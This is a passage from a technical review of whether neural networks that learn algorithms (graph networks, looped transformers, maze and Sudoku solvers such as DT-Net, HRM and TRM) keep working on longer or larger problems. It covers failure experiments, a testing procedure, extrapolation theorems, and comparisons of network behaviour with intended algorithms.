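| Set the hidden state to zero every four steps, keeping the record of reached nodes | Five became exact; the other flooded by step five |
| Set the degree input to a typical value | All became exact |
| Use chains of smaller cliques, 68 and 83 hops deep | All were exact |
| Raise the degree input to 1.9 on mazes | All flooded |

The reset shows that the hidden state carries the flood, and the other changes show that the degree input triggers it. In training, this input averaged 0.62 and was at most 1.38 for 99% of nodes. In the chains of 16-node cliques, every node's input was at or above 1.88, the training maximum.

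A hidden state might instead count steps and flood at a learned number. To test this, the researchers gave the networks a typical degree input for the first part of a run and then restored the true, unusual one. One network normally flooded at step 16. After 32 steps with the typical input, it should flood at step 33 if it counts steps, or at step 48 if its state changes only under the unusual input. It flooded at step 40. By thresholds set in advance, none of the six networks behaved like a counter, three behaved as if only the unusual input mattered, and three fell in between.

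Summing over neighbours can cause similar trouble even without a degree input. In the original network, each node averaged its neighbours' states. When the researchers removed the degree input and replaced the averages with sums, 15 of 23 networks failed under full backpropagation and 10 of 23 failed with the state detached. With averages and no degree input, none failed. A node in the chains sums the states of 15 to 18 neighbours, compared with a median of 5 in training. Scaling the hidden-state sum down to five neighbours' worth made 15 of the 25 failing networks exact, so the size of the sum explains much of the problem but not all. Some of these networks also failed in the opposite way, reaching nodes late or never.

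#### Floods at a fixed step

The benchmark's own networks have no degree input and take a maximum over neighbours, so neither explanation applies to them, but some still flooded. Among the networks that had learned the task on small graphs, 3 of 7 with a design called GIN, 1 of 10 PGNs and none of 8 with a third design flooded on the longest chains. Each network that flooded began at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense chains, which was step 18 for one GIN and about step 39 for another. This looks like counting, but the study did not examine what these networks' hidden states contain.

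None of the SALSA-CLRS test sets is both deep and dense, so the late floods that a high degree input causes can't appear on the benchmark. Its 800-node random graphs are dense enough to cause errors in the network with the degree input, which identified 65% of parents correctly under full backpropagation and 80% with the state detached. But the search on these graphs ends after about four hops, so the result looks like an ordinary loss of accuracy on larger graphs. Floods that start at a fixed step need only depth. On the benchmark's deepest set, Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes, one GIN flooded at step 18 or 19 in 199 of 200 graphs.

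#### What repaired the network

Holding the degree input at a typical value made all 46 networks exact on all 21 test sets, and so did training without that input. Adding 200 chains of eight cliques to the training graphs also worked. The added graphs did not have to be deep, since adding 2,000 shorter chains, no deeper than the existing training graphs, made every network perfect on the deep tests. Adding 2,000 deep but sparse grids left one network flooding and did not fix the errors on dense 800-node graphs. The original training set was therefore mostly missing dense graphs. The researchers had wrongly predicted that deeper training graphs would not change the rate of floods.

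The evidence for detaching the hidden state is weaker. Full backpropagation and detaching gave different outcomes in six seeds, and detaching did better in all six. If the methods were equally good, the same method would do better in all six seeds one time in 32, a p-value of 0.031. Correcting for the study's eight main comparisons raises the p-value to 0.16. The three networks trained with detaching that the researchers probed also flooded once the degree input reached between 2.2 and 2.9. In a version of the network with a different update, all 23 seeds failed under both methods.

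Two remedies from the work on mazes and parity also failed to prevent all flooding. With the progressive loss, 5 of 23 networks flooded, and with random starting states, 1 of 23 did.

### When a network cannot chain its steps

The flooding networks had a usable step that later broke down. Low scores on longer problems can also mean that a network never learned to apply its step more than once. Rodkin, Orel and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (Findings of ACL 2026), using cellular automata of 20 cells. The network saw ten successive rows, had to infer the rule, and predicted the row one to four steps ahead. None of the test rules appeared in training.

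The researchers trained a separate four-layer transformer for each distance. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the one-step error merely compounded.

| Steps ahead | Rows entirely right | Expected from compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% |
| 3 | Below 25% | 86% |
| 4 | Below 25% | 81% |

Compounding errors explain little of this drop in accuracy. Inferring the rule was not the main obstacle either. When Rodkin and colleagues supplied the rule, the network became nearly perfect at one step but did about as badly as before at two or more. It had to compute all the steps within four layers, without outputting any intermediate row.

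Adding layers improved three-step accuracy up to about 12 layers, but four-step accuracy was still poor at 16. Widening the layers made little difference. Adaptive computation time, which lets the network repeat its layers, improved two-step prediction but not three- or four-step prediction. Training the transformer to write out every intermediate row raised its accuracy above 90% at all four distances.

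Each network trained on the same distance it faced in the test, so this does not test length generalisation. It does show that high one-step accuracy does not guarantee that a network can chain steps, even with training on longer chains. It also shows why a tester should check that the network has room for the steps a problem needs, because otherwise a low score is weak evidence about the quality of its update.

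### A procedure for testing

1. Run the reference algorithm on every test problem and record how many steps it takes. Then build sets that vary size, depth and density one at a time, as far as the problem allows, and include at least one set that is both deep and dense. For addition, the length of the longest carry takes the place of depth.

2. Record the range of every input, and of every sum the network computes, on the training and test problems. Look at how common each value is as well as at the extremes, since the floods began where training examples were rare. If a test value lies in a thin part of the training range or outside it, try holding it at a typical value. If this restores accuracy, the fault lies in that input and not in the number of steps.

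3. Train with many seeds and report each result. In one of Kavuncu and Hafez's designs, the average score at step 60 was 43%, but that average combined two networks that lasted to the end with three that stopped early. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found large differences between seeds on 100-digit addition, and linked them to the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) kept the data the same and still found large differences among five seeds.

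4. State what the number of seeds can rule out. If the true failure rate were 12%, a set of 23 seeds would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.88²³ ≈ 0.05). The result of 0 failures in 23 therefore still allows a failure rate of up to 12% at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 seeds without a failure.

5. Score how far execution stays exact, as well as the final answer. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi use the greatest distance up to which at least 95% of nodes, at every distance, are reached at the right step. On the longest chains, which go up to 108 hops, the six flooding networks scored between 5 and 25. The share of correct parents is much less informative on mazes, where always naming the lowest-numbered neighbour is right more than half the time.

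6. Run the test far past the training horizon, and report the longest run tested. One GIN was exact on the long chains until step 94, so a test that stopped at 90 steps would have missed its flood.

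## Proving that a trained network will keep working

A test can cover only a finite number of problems, so a network that passes may still fail on a longer run. A proof can cover infinitely many graphs at once, but only for networks that meet its assumptions. It may establish any of three things:

- **Existence:** some setting of the weights runs the algorithm.
- **Learnability:** training finds such weights.
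- **Extrapolation:** the trained network stays correct on larger inputs or longer runs.

It is usually easiest to prove that a network capable of running the algorithm exists, but such a proof gives the least information about a trained network. Kratsios and colleagues prove that an algorithm's circuit can be converted into a network of almost any feed-forward design. They conclude that the ability to represent an algorithm is a baseline, and that designers should compare architectures on other grounds, such as how well they train. Some extrapolation theorems prove that a network is accurate on every input if its training loss is low enough, but they don't establish whether training reaches that loss.

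### What a network does outside its training range

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu et al., 2021) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit in a network with one hidden layer switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, the output follows a straight line. Suppose a network learns x² for x up to 2, and its last straight piece passes through (1, 1) and (2, 4). At x = 10 it outputs 28 instead of 100.

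A straight line is exactly right if the target is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on a linear function matches it everywhere as the number of training examples approaches infinity, provided the examples cover every direction. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and the result of training has an exact formula.

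In the Bellman–Ford update, adding an edge's length to a neighbour's distance is linear, but taking the minimum of the sums is not. This makes the case for algorithmic alignment more precise, because extrapolation to larger graphs or longer edges depends on building the task's nonlinear operations into the architecture or the input features. But the theorem holds only with unlimited data, and it does not show that a whole graph network stays accurate over many steps.

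### Pinning down Bellman–Ford with eight small graphs

Suppose a node's current distance from the source is 9. One neighbour has a distance of 3 from the source and is connected to the node by an edge of length 5. Another has a distance of 6 and is connected by an edge of length 1. The update sets the node's distance to min(9, 3 + 5, 6 + 1) = 7.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, begin with a network that has only five parameters. At each node it computes

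ReLU(w × min ReLU(p·d + q·ℓ + b) + c),

where the minimum runs over the node's neighbours, d is a neighbour's distance and ℓ is the length of the edge. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, with ℓ = 0. Nodes that the search has not reached start with a very large distance, β.

The training set has eight graphs. In four of them, a single edge joins the source A to an unreached node B, and its length a is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The right output at B is a. If A supplies the smallest message and both ReLUs are on, the network outputs wq·a + (wb + c). For the first two graphs, this requires

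2wq + (wb + c) = 2 and 4wq + (wb + c) = 4.

The only solution is wq = 1 and wb + c = 0. In the other four graphs, B already has a distance of 10, 12, 14 or 16, and an edge of length 0 joins it to an unreached node C. The right output at C is B's distance, so wp must be 1 by the same reasoning. The network then computes min(d + ℓ), the Bellman–Ford update, on every graph whose edge lengths are non-negative and add up to less than β. The individual weights can vary. For example, with b = c = 0, the weights p = q = 2 and w = 0.5 give the same update as p = q = w = 1.

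Two equations are enough to determine wq and wb + c, but the proof uses four graphs because a network could fit some of them by accident. If B's own message is the smallest, the output doesn't depend on a, so it can be right for at most one of the four lengths. The same is true if the inner ReLU outputs zero. That leaves at least two graphs to provide the equations.

The result also covers networks with small training errors. If the error at every node of the eight training graphs is below ε/20, then after one update on any graph, each node's distance is off by at most ε times the correct distance, plus ε. With ε = 0.1, training errors below 0.005 guarantee that a distance of 50 is off by at most 5.1.

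#### Larger networks

A larger network can use its spare weights to fit a few small graphs without learning the rule. For these networks, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to η times the number of non-zero weights. They consider a network of L layers that learns K steps of Bellman–Ford, with m layers in each of its sub-networks. The proof has three steps:

1. Some network with mL + mK + K non-zero weights runs the algorithm exactly. For K = L = m = 2, that is 10 weights.
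2. No network with fewer can fit the chosen training graphs, so the lowest possible loss is η(mL + mK + K).
3. A network close to that loss has only enough weights for a chain of K updates, each of which takes a minimum and rescales it. The training graphs' edge lengths then fix the scales, much as they fixed wp and wq.

If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the network's outputs on any graph in the class are within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct K-step distances. M is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs, and the theorem requires ε < η < 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)).

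The lowest loss is known, so anyone can check a trained network by computing its loss on a few small graphs. A low training error alone is not enough, as the premature floods showed.

The theorem assumes a built-in minimum and carefully chosen training graphs. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the theorem's loss, which includes the number of non-zero weights, because that number changes only in jumps. Nerem and colleagues therefore trained with an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values. They report that a two-layer network trained this way on two steps of Bellman–Ford met the theorem's conditions. The table gives average relative errors on random graphs of 1,000 nodes with about five neighbours each.

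| Training | One pass (2 steps) | Three passes (6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| With L1 penalty | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| Without penalty | 1.83% | 9.51% |

Without the penalty, repeating the network made its errors much larger. The theorem limits the error of only a single pass, and that error can compound when the network runs again. If each pass may be off by 1%, the answer after 100 passes could be 2.7 times the correct value. Six steps are too few to show whether errors build up this way.

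The trained network's first layer also multiplied the intermediate distances by some number a, and its second layer divided them by a. The network's raw hidden values would therefore differ from Bellman–Ford's distances even though the procedure is the same.

### Any graph size from a finite training set

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove a more general theorem. It needs a measure of distance between inputs under which, for any chosen r, some finite training set has an example within r of every possible input. Both the network and the target algorithm must also have Lipschitz constants, which here limit how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If these constants are B and B*, and x′ is the training example nearest to x, then

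error at x ≤ B·r + error at x′ + B*·r.

With B = B* = 2, r = 0.01 and a training error of 0.01, the error is at most 0.05 on any input. To control B, training applies a penalty whenever a computable upper limit on B exceeds the limit for the target.

A finite set of graphs can come close to infinitely many others because a node's result in a K-layer network depends only on nodes within K hops, and because averages and minimums give a node with 300 identical neighbours the same result as a node with three. A plain sum, however, can equal the number of neighbours in a complete graph, where every node neighbours every other. Complete graphs of different sizes then stay at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite set comes close to all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to unrestricted sums. This doesn't prove that they must fail, but sums did cause many failures in the premature-flood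 experiments.

The theorem covers K steps of Bellman–Ford and some other dynamic programs with a limited number of stages. It also covers PageRank, which scores a node's importance by repeatedly averaging its neighbours' scores. Each PageRank step multiplies the upper bound on the remaining error by a damping factor. If this factor is 0.85, 29 steps bring the error below 1% on a graph of any size. No fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps is enough for every graph, because a path of 1,000 edges can need 1,000 steps. For shortest paths, the theorem therefore covers only K steps, even though the graph can have any number of nodes, so it does not establish length generalisation.

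The general theorem gives no efficient way to find the training set. For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues construct one from K + 1 path graphs and use a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimise directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, with ε below ½, every K-step distance x is correct to within ε(x + 1). This guarantee holds only for networks that have exactly K layers and send a single number in each message. The edge lengths in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty also grow exponentially with K.

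Neither theorem proves that gradient descent reaches the required loss, but gradient descent worked well in small experiments. Wittig and colleagues trained networks on two or three steps of Bellman–Ford, using three random seeds. With their penalty, the test error was about 0.003 on graphs of both 64 and 1,024 nodes. An ordinary L1 penalty gave about 0.006. An L2 penalty, based on squared weights, gave about 0.03 at both sizes and varied widely between seeds. The input also has to mark the source node, because test error stayed above 0.8 without that mark.

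### Learning instructions exactly

In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out that Nerem and colleagues do not show that training reaches the low-loss region. Their own theorem covers training and guarantees exact execution with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

Each node holds a row of bits divided into blocks. An instruction links a pattern in one block to a set of output bits. For example, it might copy a bit received from a neighbour into the slot for outgoing messages. The training data is a list of instructions, with no graphs. Many networks with different random starting weights learn the same list. To run the algorithm, each node repeatedly averages these networks' outputs, rounds every bit to 0 or 1 and sends the message bits to its neighbours.

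The first part of the proof shows that instructions of this kind can express any algorithm in which nodes compute locally and exchange messages in rounds, as long as memory, message size and the number of neighbours are bounded. The second part uses the NTK formula to calculate the average result of training. For every valid combination of blocks, including those absent from the training data, each average output falls on the correct side of the rounding threshold. Individual networks vary around this average because their starting weights differ, so the last part shows how many networks are needed to make a wrong bit sufficiently unlikely.

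Rounding removes small errors before the next step, as in the discrete networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. The number of networks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the chance of a wrong bit falls exponentially as networks are added. A run 1,000 times longer therefore needs a fixed number of extra networks, if nothing else changes.

The theorem covers breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford, but these algorithms need a distinct number for every node. With 10-bit numbers, they can handle at most 1,023 nodes. Message flooding, in which nodes pass on a message until all of them have it, needs no such numbers, so it works on graphs of any size if no node has too many neighbours.

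These assumptions are far from ordinary training because the networks must be infinitely wide and the training data already contains the complete program. The calculated bounds also require thousands of networks even when the message length or the largest number of neighbours is below 10. Message flooding was the only algorithm that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could feasibly test with trained networks. On all trees of seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as they added networks, and it reached 100% with far fewer networks than the bounds require. They checked that the instructions for the other algorithms were correct but did not train networks on them.

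Another test used the NTK formula in place of trained networks. Message flooding stayed exact on complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes when messages were rounded before they were added. Rounding the sum instead made accuracy fall as the graphs grew, because negative outputs from some neighbours could cancel a positive bit from another.

### Why extra loops help and then hurt

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* analyses how a simplified looped transformer trains and how it behaves when run for more loops than in training. Its task is to decide whether a path connects each pair of nodes in a graph.

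The input is a matrix P that describes a random walk. Its entry for nodes i and j is the chance that a walker at i will be at j after one step, and the walker stays where it is at least half the time. The matrix power Pᵐ gives the chances after m steps, which are above zero for any two nodes at most m edges apart.

In each loop, attention uses the current state H three times, twice to compare every row with every other row and once to combine the rows using the resulting scores. Apart from the effect of the weights, this replaces H with H³, so the state goes from P to P³, P⁹ and P²⁷. After t loops it covers 3ᵗ steps of the walk, which is 27 after three loops and 243 after five.

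The network reports a connection only if the pair's score passes a threshold (½ in the experiments), so reaching a node is not enough. A random walk spreads slowly, so distant nodes have very low scores at first. Three loops are enough to reach across the 15 edges of a 16-node path. But a network trained with three loops on 4-node paths needed six loops, or 729 steps, to solve 16-node paths exactly, and it failed with more than six.

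#### How training sets the upper limit

The training target is the state in which the walker is equally likely to be at any node it can reach. After K loops, the walk has usually not spread that evenly, so some error remains. The paper proves that training reduces this error by mixing in a matrix E, in which every entry is 1/N for a graph of N nodes. After t loops the state is

E + γᵉ(P³ᵗ − E), with e = (3ᵗ − 1)/2,

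where P³ᵗ means P to the power 3ᵗ. The trained weights affect the result only through the number γ. If γ is 1, the network computes the random walk exactly. A slightly smaller γ shrinks the unfinished part of the walk and so lowers the training loss. The best value makes γᵉ equal to κ/(κ + δ) at the training depth, where δ is the average squared error left in the walk and κ is the average number of separate pieces in the training graphs, minus one.

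E contains no information about the graph and gives every pair the same positive entry, even if no path connects them. Each loop triples the length of the walk but also roughly triples the exponent of γ. Suppose training with three loops sets γᵉ to 0.99, and the test graph has two pieces of equal size. The table gives the scores once the walk has spread evenly through each piece.

| Loops | Steps of the walk | Value of γᵉ | Score of an unconnected pair |
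|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

At eight loops the score passes ½, so the network wrongly reports that the two pieces are connected. With too few loops, it misses real connections. The same update extends the walk and strengthens the false background, so repeating it eventually produces false connections unless the training error δ was exactly zero.

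#### How far the safe range extends

More training loops leave less error in the walk, which moves γ closer to 1 and widens the safe range. Let H be the number of loops that the hardest training graph needs, by the paper's measure. Under regularity conditions on the training graphs, and for large H, a single test depth T solves every graph that needs fewer than T loops. The training data alone determines T, and T − K grows in proportion to H × 3^(K−H). If the training graphs are paths of s nodes, then in the limit of very long paths, training with K = H loops guarantees success on paths of up to nearly s² nodes, and one more training loop raises this to nearly s⁴.

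The experiments showed a similar pattern. H is about 5 for 13-node training paths. The table gives the longest paths the network solved in graphs of 8,192 nodes.

| Training loops | Longest paths solved |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 nodes |
| 4 | 56 nodes |
| 5 | 1,000 nodes |
| 6 | 4,096 nodes, the longest tested |

These figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers used the test results to choose the number of test loops. They also trained almost to the theoretical optimum, using an exact reduction to four numbers.

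The paper proves that gradient descent reaches the best γ, but this can take very long when training uses many loops. The gradient is proportional to a power of γ, and the exponent grows with the number of loops. If γ starts at 0.96, this factor is about 0.2 for four loops and about 10⁻⁵⁸ for eight. In an experiment that trained all 32,768 weights with Adam, a standard optimiser, eight-loop networks starting at 0.96 did not improve, even with ten times the computation. Starting γ near 0.999 let them solve every test graph, but even before training, networks with that start solved harder graphs than networks starting at 0.96.

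This theorem covers training as well as longer runs, but for a much simplified transformer. It assumes symmetric starting weights and training on the whole distribution of graphs instead of a finite sample. The weight matrices also fix the number of nodes, so the harder test graphs have longer paths or larger connected pieces but the same number of nodes. The attention omits softmax, which ordinary transformers use to turn scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Looped language models can also lose accuracy when they run for too long, but the formula for the safe range does not apply to them because softmax would break the exact cubing.

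## Comparing the network's behaviour with the intended algorithm

Most trained networks do not meet the assumptions of these proofs, so researchers have to compare the networks with the intended algorithm experimentally. Different algorithms can give the same right answers, so a better method than checking accuracy is to list the procedures a network might have learned, find inputs on which their outputs differ, and see which output the network gives. The most useful inputs are those on which a candidate algorithm is wrong, since a network is unlikely to make the same mistakes by accident.

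### A maze with a loop

Dead-end filling solves a maze by repeatedly filling in every open cell that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the target, until no such cell is left. A shortest-path search runs breadth-first search from the start and then traces the route back from the target. In the maze below, S is the start, T is the target, dots are open cells and # marks a wall.

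```
Maze        Dead-end filling   Shortest path
#######     #######            #######
#S...T#     #S...T#            #S...T#
##.#.##     ##.#.##            #######
##...##     ##...##            #######
###.###     #######            #######
###.###     #######            #######
#######     #######            #######
```

Dead-end filling removes the bottom cell and then the one above it, and stops there because each of the eight cells in the loop has at least two open neighbours. The search keeps only the direct route. If a wall replaced the open cell on the right-hand side of the loop, the lower part would become a dead end, and both procedures would return the same path. They also do so on every maze without loops, because such a maze has only one route between any two cells.

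The position of the loop matters too. Another procedure might keep every cell on any route from start to target that never visits a cell twice. On this maze, it gives the same output as dead-end filling. But if the loop were at the end of a side corridor, dead-end filling would keep both the corridor and the loop, while the other procedure would remove them.

### Two maze networks

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) tested two trained networks in this way. DT-Net is the recurrent maze network of Bansal and colleagues, trained with input recall and the progressive loss. PI-Net is the path-independent network of Anil and colleagues, which uses an equation solver to find its fixed point. Both were trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 9 by 9 cells, each with exactly one open neighbour at the start. Dead-end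 filling and shortest-path search give identical answers on such mazes, so the training data could not distinguish between the two methods.

The researchers varied the size of the maze, the number of loops and the number of open neighbours at the start. They accepted any valid path of minimal length.

| Change to the maze | Dead-end filling | Shortest-path search | DT-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, without loops | Right | Right | Right |
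| Loops added | Leaves loops standing | Right | Usually leaves loops standing |
| Start may have several neighbours | Right | Right | 72% right at 9 by 9 |

With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate beyond 59 by 59. Its accuracy also depended on the equation solver. PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze when one of the solver's memory limits was set to 40, which appears to be the original value. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000. A low score may therefore result from the solver's settings rather than a fault in the learned block.

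Adding loops to the mazes quickly reduced the accuracy of both networks, and running DT-Net for more than 30 steps did not help. The loops stayed in its output, as they do in dead-end filling. The researchers therefore compared DT-Net with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where dead-end filling is wrong. Agreement was close to perfect with and without loops, which is strong evidence that DT-Net was not running a shortest-path search. PI-Net's output rarely matched that of dead-end filling exactly, but it usually looked similar, with some segments of the path missing.

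The networks matched dead-end filling less well when the start could have several neighbours. When the start could be anywhere in a 9 by 9 maze, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Dead-end filling solves all of these mazes, because it never fills the start and removes extra branches there like any others, so DT-Net agreed with it on only 72% of them. DT-Net's accuracy was probably below 72% on the mazes where the start had several neighbours, because the 72% also covers mazes where it had only one.

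Accuracy fell as the number of neighbours rose, but the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew. More steps did not help. Many of the mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it, although some outputs lacked large parts of the path. DT-Net may make these mistakes because it learned a rule for the start that assumes a single exit. Such a rule would be right on every training maze, but nobody has shown that the network uses it.

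### Retraining on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with loops. They used DT-Net's design, but replaced PI-Net with a simpler fixed-point network called IT-Net because PI-Net's original code was hard to adapt for training. To create loops, they opened each wall between neighbouring passages with a set probability. Setting this probability to 1% raised overall accuracy sharply, particularly for DT-Net.

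A 9 by 9 maze has 16 places where opening a wall creates a loop, so at the 1% setting about 15% of the training mazes would contain one. A 49 by 49 maze has 576 such places and would average nearly six loops. Larger test mazes with the same setting are therefore harder both because of their size and because they have more loops.

As the share of loops in training rose, the networks became more accurate overall but worse at generalising to larger mazes. DT-Net trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The retrained networks' outputs did not clearly match any algorithm the researchers could identify. The two designs scored about equally, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the architecture.

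Knutson and colleagues wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. This would explain why DT-Net's behaviour resembles dead-end filling. But training did not find a shortest-path search, even though such a search fits the mazes with loops and works at every size.

### Right answers from states that never settle

Dead-end filling reaches a fixed point, but DT-Net's hidden state usually does not, even when its answer is right. Knutson and colleagues examined the states from steps 3,001 to 3,400 on loop-free mazes, 100 of each size. They used a method from topology to count the clusters the states form and the loops they trace.

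PI-Net and IT-Net reached a fixed point on every maze in this test. DT-Net did so on 15 of the 9 by 9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. It ended up alternating between two states on 79 to 100 mazes of each size. In most of the remaining cases, its states traced one loop or jumped between two loops. These patterns were unrelated to accuracy. DT-Net solved every maze, while PI-Net made mistakes on 69 by 69 mazes even though it had reached a fixed point.

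The answer can stay right while the hidden state keeps changing, because the output need not depend on the whole state. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and the output layer uses only the first. If the state alternates between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), it moves by the same distance at every step, but the answer is always 1. A tester comparing such a network with an algorithm should therefore check separately whether the output and the hidden state have settled.

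### Failures on easy Sudokus

Sudoku has no single intended algorithm, but any systematic method should be able to fill in one empty cell and leave the given digits alone. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, by Ren and Liu (2026), reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the puzzle solver with a fast and a slow recurrent module, often fails to do this. They blanked out a single row or a single cell in completed grids, and HRM kept the right answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. In some cases it found the answer and then lost it, and in others it never solved a puzzle with one empty cell. It can also change the given digits, because nothing in its design protects them.

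Ren and Liu trace the problem to training only on very hard puzzles. HRM almost never saw a nearly finished grid during training, so it was rarely trained to leave one unchanged. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits filled in, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The original failures are good evidence that HRM had not learned a general method for Sudoku, but they do not show how it solves hard puzzles.

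On those puzzles, the solution usually came suddenly. A puzzle's error fell quickly at first, stayed level for many segments, and then dropped to zero within one or a few. Averaging over many puzzles hides the sudden drop. If ten puzzles each go from wrong to right in a single jump, one per segment, their average error falls in ten even steps.

Ren and Liu also plotted how the hidden state moved. Some runs reached the answer almost at once, some stayed near one state before jumping to the solution, some wandered without finding it, and some settled permanently on a wrong answer. In one example, the hidden state was drawn to both a right and a wrong fixed point. Runs that started nearer the right one reached it in a step or two, while those nearer the wrong one stayed there for many segments or permanently.

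The wrong state was a shallow low point in the number of rule violations (surplus digits in a row, column or box). Moving from this state towards the solution slightly increased the number before reducing it to zero. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this number.

### What more attempts achieved

If HRM settles on the first fixed point it reaches, giving it several different attempts should help. Ren and Liu varied the attempts by swapping the digits, for example turning every 1 into a 7, and by running ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. They chose the final answer by majority vote among the runs that HRM's stopping signal had ended.

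| Method | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Easier copies in training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Swapped digits | 73.2% |
| Ten saved versions and swapped digits | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

On 30 by 30 mazes, similar methods raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%, and almost all of the gain came from the ten saved versions. These scores may understate how many mazes the networks solve. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that many of a related network's apparent errors on such mazes were valid alternative paths.

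Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning. They argue that it does not approach the solution gradually, and that the number of attempts should matter much less for deliberate reasoning. The second argument is weak, because several attempts can also help a systematic algorithm. For example, a backtracking program that tries the digits in order from 1 to 9 and must stop after a fixed time would solve more puzzles if it made several attempts with the digits swapped, since swapping changes which options it tries first. The gain from swapping digits does show that HRM's success depends on which symbols stand for which digits, and a purely logical method would not depend on that.

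### Guessing or searching

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (Efstathiou and Balwani, 2026) found much the same behaviour in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), HRM's smaller successor. Each run produced an early hypothesis and moved into a region that depended on where it began, and failed runs stayed at a high error. Efstathiou and Balwani describe this as an adaptive search among stable states. Their description partly overlaps with Ren and Liu's "guessing", so the two accounts differ clearly only if guessing means that each attempt is independent of the one before.

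Later results count against that stronger meaning. If every step were a fresh guess, a network would soon lose a correct answer. Krishna and colleagues ran an attention-based TRM for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus, and it solved 875. In 859 of those, it never lost the solution after finding it. In the other 16, it temporarily lost the solution but recovered it by the end.

If each step were an independent guess, many short runs would also work as well as a few long ones. *Equilibrium Reasoners* reports that restarting from new random states helped only when each run had at least about four steps, so a run in its networks needs several steps to produce a useful candidate. These networks were trained with random starts and noise, so HRM might behave differently.

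A recursive network's signal for when to stop can also often identify a right answer. Sghaier and colleagues ran TRM 100 times with added noise on each of a set of pencil puzzles. At least one run was right on 96.0% of the puzzles. Choosing the run with the best stopping score gave 94.6%, compared with 86.2% for the most common answer and 80.0% for a random run. In a related result described by Glass and colleagues, taking the answer of the first ensemble member to stop gave 97% on Sudoku-Extreme. Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, used the stopping signal to steer noisy runs and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 85.9% to 98.0%, but found it a poor guide on hard mazes.

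#### Whether failed runs are stuck

Many runs that look like failures have not finished. When Krishna and colleagues extended TRM from its usual 16 steps to 512, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in the attention-based version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in another version. In the attention-based version, the puzzles solved late took a median of 62 steps, and their hidden states were still changing substantially at step 16. The solution still arrived suddenly, usually with the largest change in the answer state up to that point. Puzzles that remained unsolved were no harder by the dataset's ratings, and their states were still active at step 512.

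Extra steps helped much less in the experiments of Sghaier and colleagues. On a separate test set of pencil puzzles, running TRM for 1,600 steps instead of 16 raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 69.4%. Using the same amount of computation for 100 noisy runs of 16 steps gave 89.8%. The two studies used different trained networks and puzzles. Both results could be right if, as *Equilibrium Reasoners* suggests, more steps help a run that is already heading for a correct stable state, while restarts help when a run has settled into a wrong one or the correct one is hard to reach.

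A state can hold up a run for a long time without being a true fixed point. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that slow runs of several recursive models lingered near saddles, which draw states in from some directions and let them escape in others. The answers there were nearly right, such as Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits or maze routes that ended in dead ends. A tiny difference in the starting state could greatly change how long a run took.

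Lai and colleagues also followed a small looped transformer as it learned to solve systems of eight equations in which every number is 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, many wrong answers were stable, and each run settled on a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, these wrong answers became saddles, which are stable in some directions but unstable in others, and the network began to solve the systems. This suggests that a network can learn to solve a problem partly by making wrong answers unstable.

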